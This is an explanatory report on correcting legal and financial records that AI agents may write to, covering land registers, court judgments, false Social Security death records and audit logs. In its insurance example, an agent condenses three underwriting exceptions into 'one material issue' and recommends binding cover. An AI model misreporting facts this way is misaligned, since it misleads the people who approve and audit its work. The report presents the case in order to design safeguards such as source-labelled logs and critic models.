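There is still little public evidence of real losses, partly because few people use agents to buy things. In April, Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited, and the examples that lawyers discuss are mostly hypothetical. One documented loss came in March 2025, when an attacker broke into the control panel of AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrencies, and made it send about 55 ether, then worth roughly $106,000. This was theft rather than a mistake by the model, but the transfer was still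 final.

Kiplinger recommends giving an agent a separate bank account with a limited balance. If the account has no overdraft and no link to the user's savings, the agent can lose only the money in it, regardless of which network carries the payment or how a court later rules on consent.

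## Correcting legal records after an agent has changed them

A disputed payment usually involves a payer, a recipient and their banks. But a wrong entry in a legal record can harm people who have never dealt with the agent or its owner, because others may look it up and act on it.

That effect makes a record legal, whatever kind of database holds it. Some entries also create or end a right by themselves. If the manufacturer's agent mistypes Northgate's address in its own supplier system, a letter goes to the wrong address. But if a lender's agent gets a mortgage removed from the English land register by mistake and the owner then sells the house, the lender may lose its claim on it.

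| Record | What an entry can do | Agents writing to it in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings and judgments | Fix what one party owes another | No confirmed case |
| Land titles | Make somebody the owner, or give a lender a claim on the property | Dubai comes closest |
| Company registers | Show outsiders who runs a company | No confirmed case |
| Benefit and tax files | Start, stop or reduce payments | No confirmed case |
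| Insurance contracts | Oblige the insurer to pay valid claims | No confirmed case |

The missing cases are weak evidence that no such agents exist, since an agency or insurer may run one without announcing it.

In September 2026, Dubai's Land Department launched a platform on which AI reads passports and sales contracts and fills in property developers' registration forms. Eligible registrations are approved as soon as the developer submits them, according to WAM's *Dubai Land Department launches AI-powered 'Initial Registration' platform for developers* (2026). The announcement does not specify whether a model or fixed rules decide which registrations are eligible, so the approval step may be ordinary automation, with AI used only to read the documents and fill in the forms.

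HM Land Registry has automated some changes to titles in England, apparently with conventional software. Its *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) gives the example of removing a dead owner's name. The registry also plans to automate residential mortgage applications in 2026/27, according to Legal Futures' *Land Registry eyes “step-change in automation” with digital remortgage*. It uses AI to help staff search its guidance, and to extract planning conditions and similar restrictions from councils' old files for a separate legal register that home buyers search. Neither use lets an AI agent decide who owns a house. For one London council, the extraction took four people four weeks, compared with an estimated 20 people and three months without AI, according to HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). The results passed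 every quality check.

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes an agent that can recommend accepting a risk but cannot commit the insurer. Its prompt forbids binding decisions, and its output has no field that could trigger one.

### Why a correction is a new entry

Suppose a lender checks a register on Tuesday, and the registrar corrects a mistake in it on Wednesday. If the correction overwrites Tuesday's entry, the lender can no longer prove what it saw. A database rollback would cause the same problem, because it restores the old values without recording what happened in between.

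*Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment companies vet merchants, recommends keeping the original evidence and decision, then adding the corrected evidence, the reason for the correction and the new outcome. Nobody should rewrite the history to make the first decision look better supported. The company must also limit current reliance on the old entry, or people will keep acting on it.

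### A clerical mistake in a US federal court

Federal courts can correct simple mistakes quickly. Under part (a) of *Rule 60. Relief from a Judgment or Order*, the procedure is short:

1. Somebody notices a clerical mistake, or one that arose from oversight or omission, in a judgment, an order or another part of the record. Part (a) sets no deadline.
2. A party asks the court to correct it, or the judge acts without a request.
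3. The judge decides whether to notify the parties first. The rule allows a correction with or without notice.
4. If an appeal is already pending in a higher court, the judge needs that court's permission.
5. The judge corrects the record. The rule permits this but does not require it.

A law professor's blog post on *Garimendi v. Hennin* (2012) gives the standard example of a copying error, in which a jury awards $100,000 but the judgment records $10,000. A judge can safely fix this with little formal process, because the correction doesn't change what the jury decided. According to the post, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has also allowed corrections of mistakes that look very different from copying errors.

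If an agent drafts the judgment and drops a zero, part (a) of the rule covers the error. But if the agent overlooks an invoice when it adds up the damages and the judge adopts the total, the party who lost money will probably have to appeal or use part (b), because the judge meant to award that figure. A request under part (b) must come within a reasonable time, and within a year if the ground is an ordinary mistake, new evidence or fraud. The request does not suspend the judgment, according to the text published by EDRM, a legal-technology organisation.

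Part (a) does not provide for anyone who acted on the wrong figure before it was corrected, such as a bank that lent to the losing party because that party's debt looked small.

### A mistake in the English land register

English land law does provide for such people, and its procedure is slower as a result. Schedule 4 of the Land Registration Act 2002, *Alteration of the register*, sets out when the registrar or a court may change an entry. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39* describes the steps:

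1. The applicant sends in a form that explains the mistake, the correction and the reasons for it. Anyone may apply, even without an interest in the land. There is a fee, which the registry often refunds if it caused the error.
2. The registry normally notifies the registered owner and any lender whose rights the correction would affect. They have until noon on the 15th working day after it issues the notice to respond, and can ask for longer.
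3. If nobody objects, the registry can proceed. If somebody raises an objection that is not groundless, the registry has to wait while the parties negotiate. If they can't agree, it must send the dispute to a tribunal.
4. The registrar works out whether correcting the mistake would harm a registered owner's title. If so, the change counts as rectification. An owner in possession of the land must then consent, unless the owner's fraud or carelessness helped cause the mistake or it would be unjust to leave the entry alone.
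5. If the registrar has the power to make the change, the application must succeed unless there are exceptional circumstances.
6. People who lost money can claim compensation, which the Act calls indemnity.

The fourth step depends on physical facts, such as who occupies the land. In one of the guide's examples, the register shows a house with a large garden, although a previous owner had sold most of the garden as a building plot. If the registered owner of the house occupies the plot, removing it from the title deprives them of land, so the change is rectification. If the buyer of the plot occupies it, the same change harms nobody and is an ordinary alteration. An agent that saw only the documents could not tell which case applied.

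The procedure also covers only mistakes in the register. If an agent drafts a deed with the wrong boundary and the registry copies it accurately, the register contains no mistake in the legal sense. The registrar cannot correct the deed under Schedule 4, so the parties may have to go to court. In NRAM v Evans, the Court of Appeal held that whether an entry is a mistake depends on the position when the registry made it, as Hicks explains in The Lawyer. A later change may still justify bringing the register up to date.

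### When somebody has relied on the wrong entry

A buyer of registered land can generally ignore interests that the register doesn't show. Tanfield Chambers' *In what circumstances can a court alter or rectify the land register* explains that the law limits corrections because nobody could safely rely on the register if a court could always restore the true position. In Rees v 82 Portland Place Investments (2020), the registry had made an error in recording a tenant's claim to a longer lease, but leaving the register uncorrected was not unjust, according to Estates Gazette's *Legal notes*.

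Somebody has to bear the loss whether or not a record is corrected. In *Swift 1st Ltd v The Chief Land Registrar* (2015), the lender Swift had a registered charge, a claim on a house as security for its loan. The charge turned out to be forged, and the registry cancelled it. The registry refused to compensate Swift, arguing that the real owner's rights would have defeated the charge anyway, so the cancellation had cost Swift nothing. The High Court awarded Swift a full indemnity, according to Solicitors Journal's *Faith and understanding*, and the registrar lost the appeal, as Estates Gazette reported.

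The courts relied on *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002). When the register is rectified, the Act treats a lender who claimed in good faith under a forged document as if the document had been genuine. The owner keeps the house free of the forged mortgage, the lender gets money from the registry, and the registry may pursue the forger.

Claimants do not have to show that the registry was at fault. They get nothing if their loss was caused by their own fraud or wholly by their own carelessness, and a reduced sum if their carelessness was only part of the cause. The cap on compensation depends on whether the registrar corrects the mistake. Suppose a strip of land was worth £50,000 when the registry gave it to the wrong person, and is worth £150,000 today. If the mistake stays in the register, the compensation for the land cannot exceed £50,000, plus interest. If the registrar takes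 the strip back from someone who bought it in good faith, that person can claim up to £150,000.

In the year to March 2026, the registry paid £2,441,709 on 775 claims, an average of about £3,150. The largest payment was £580,183, for a forged transfer. The registry recovered only £112,192 from those responsible or from others it could pursue. It processed 4.6 million changes to the register that year, though a claim can concern a much older entry.

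These sums are small partly because the mistakes are mostly unrelated. If an agent misread the same clause in 10,000 applications and each error led to a claim of average size, the claims would total about £31 million.

### How a wrong death record spreads

Correcting the original record does not automatically correct the copies. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has had this problem with death records since long before AI agents. It records reported deaths in its main identity database and shares them with other federal agencies and outside organisations, which use them to prevent fraud.

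The Social Security Administration (SSA) recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of them (0.22%, or about 34 a day) were incorrect, according to SSA OIG's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit by the agency's inspector general. Sometimes staff type the wrong Social Security number, and sometimes a relative, a bank or another agency sends in a false report.

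*Social Security reminds workers about 'resurrecting' people wrongly declared dead* (Luhby, 2025) describes how this error affected John Reid, a 73-year-old retired postal worker in Georgia. His prescription insurer sent condolences to his family, American Express asked to hear from his executor, and the tax agency told his wife she had more time to file their return. His government pension stopped. Reid made three trips to a Social Security office 30 miles away, visited his bank four times and spent hours on the phone with the other organisations. The Social Security Administration told him it had fixed the record, but he was still waiting for $6,500 in missed payments.

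WSB-TV's *Woman declared dead by Social Security, loses her benefits* reported that Adrienne Wells-Chapman, who was recovering from heart failure, lost access to her bank account, food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Two hospitals then billed her $48,000 and $52,000.

Each of these organisations may have acted sensibly on the record it received. One mistake is therefore enough for a false death record to spread, and it spreads faster when more databases are connected. In 2026, the US made permanent the Treasury's access to the death records for Do Not Pay, a system that checks for improper payments, according to FedScoop's *SSA needs better assessment of data-sharing costs as Treasury program saves millions, GAO says*. During a pilot, this access had helped to prevent, identify or recover about $113.5 million in improper payments. That is a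 good reason to share the data, but false death records can now spread through the same connection.

The number of new entries is also growing. In October 2026, the SSA announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death, according to Afram News' *Social Security Updates 42 Million Records, Reviews 8.5 Million More*. At an error rate of 0.22%, about 37,000 of those entries would be for living people. The real number could be much lower, because an earlier round of this work focused on people whose recorded ages were implausibly high.

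#### Correcting the source and the copies

Before Social Security Administration (SSA) staff correct a false death record, agency policy requires them to document, as applicable, the source of the report and why it was wrong, the evidence for removing it, the person's proof of identity and the date of a face-to-face interview. They then remove the death from the main database, which also removes it from the file the agency shares. The SSA updates its payment records and gives the person a letter to show to banks, insurers and creditors, but the person has to do much of the work of getting other organizations' copies corrected.

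The inspector general reviewed a random sample of 175 corrections made between 2020 and 2024 and found that staff had failed to document the reason for the error or its removal in 78 (45%). In 61 of these, they hadn't created the required record at all. The inspector general attributed these failures partly to the policy that staff usually follow, which doesn't direct them to the policy that requires documentation.

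Because the agency removes the false entry, the next employee needs a documented reason to tell why someone's death disappeared from the file or to judge another death report about the same person. FOX 4's *Social Security accidentally declares Dallas woman dead four times since 2017* describes Helen Cvik, aged 94, whom the SSA listed as dead twice in 2025 alone. Her family received no explanation for any of the four errors, so it isn't clear that better notes would have prevented them, but the notes would at least have given staff a record to check.

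A company can avoid some of this by recording who receives each entry its agent makes, and sending any correction to the same recipients. If the manufacturer's agent reports the wrong legal name for Northgate to a credit agency, the manufacturer should send the agency the correction instead of leaving Northgate to discover the error when a lender turns it down. Software can also block a correction until someone enters the reason for it.

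### Submission 8871

A record can also lose facts while an agent prepares it. Bhadane and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up application for commercial property insurance, submission 8871. The property's total insured value is $8.2 million, so the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter's signature. The rules also require the file to keep every important exception to the underwriting guidelines as a separate item.

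Software reads an insurance application and records three exceptions. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends that the insurer bind the policy (commit to the cover). A junior underwriter reads the summary and approves the policy. Her login allows this, although she isn't senior enough to approve a policy of this size.

Checking the approver's seniority would catch the second fault. The first is harder to detect if the summary has replaced the three exceptions in the file, because a senior underwriter would also read about only one issue and have nothing to compare it with. Bhadane and colleagues call this narrative capture. An auditor could later find a file that looks complete even though everyone had agreed on a false fact.

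The proposed remedy is to label each item by its source. The log records the three exceptions as facts, the agent's sentence as an assertion, and the approval as a decision. An assertion can't change or replace a fact, so the contradiction between the agent's "one" and the recorded "three" stays visible and software can flag it. In the rest of the example, a senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions and approves properly. An inspector then reports a fourth exception before the insurer binds coverage, so a policy gate blocks binding pending another decision.

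A second model could also check the summary. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting*, a critic model compares every stated fact with the submission. This check works only while the original documents are still available.

### What a log must hold to serve as evidence

If the insurer had bound submission 8871 after the junior underwriter approved it, and the building had then burned down, the insurer, its customer and perhaps a court would want to know how the submission came to be bound. To explain this, the log would need to contain at least five things.

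| Entry | For submission 8871 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The agent's own identity for the summary, and the junior underwriter's for the approval | Who took each step |
| Principal | The insurer's department that the agent works for, and the authority it delegated | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Inputs | The three exceptions, the insured value and the source of each | What the insurer knew at the time |
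| Rule version | The underwriting rules in force for this application on that date | Which standard applied |
| Approval | Who approved, what authority they claimed and which record they saw | Whether a person with the right seniority agreed to this policy |

Leaving one entry out of the log can make the others much less useful. If the agent works through an employee's login, the log records the agent's actions as the employee's. If the log stores only the current rules, nobody can tell whether the company broke last year's. Recording that a reviewer clicked "approve" doesn't show whether she saw three exceptions or one, so Bhadane and colleagues store a fingerprint of the decision record with the approval. Their log accepts only additions, so an agent can't change or delete earlier entries about its own actions.

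The company also has to keep the log long enough to cover late claims. Someone claiming indemnity for an error in the English register has six years to go to court from when they learned of the claim or should have, so a mistake that surfaces after 15 years can still lead to a case in year 21. The company may need to keep paper originals too, because proving a forgery often takes a handwriting expert and the registry destroys many paper documents, keeping only electronic copies.

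### A complete log of a wrong entry

A log can't show that the entry was right. An auditor who replays the decision on submission 8871 relies on the same recorded inputs as a policy gate does. If the software that read the application had missed one of the three exceptions, every replay would miss it too.

Running the model again doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on rules whose exceptions have exceptions. In one case, a 59-year-old veteran qualified through an exemption, but Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, answered "ineligible" in all three runs. A majority vote would have given the same wrong answer and made it look better supported. People who qualify only through an exemption are the most exposed to this kind of error, because the ordinary rule excludes them.

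Even a perfect log can't establish that a record is true. With death records, it could show that a bank reported a death and that an authorised employee entered it according to current policy, even though the person was alive. The SSA's correction procedure calls for a face-to-face interview, which provides evidence from outside the record. For submission 8871, an inspector's visit to the building serves the same purpose.
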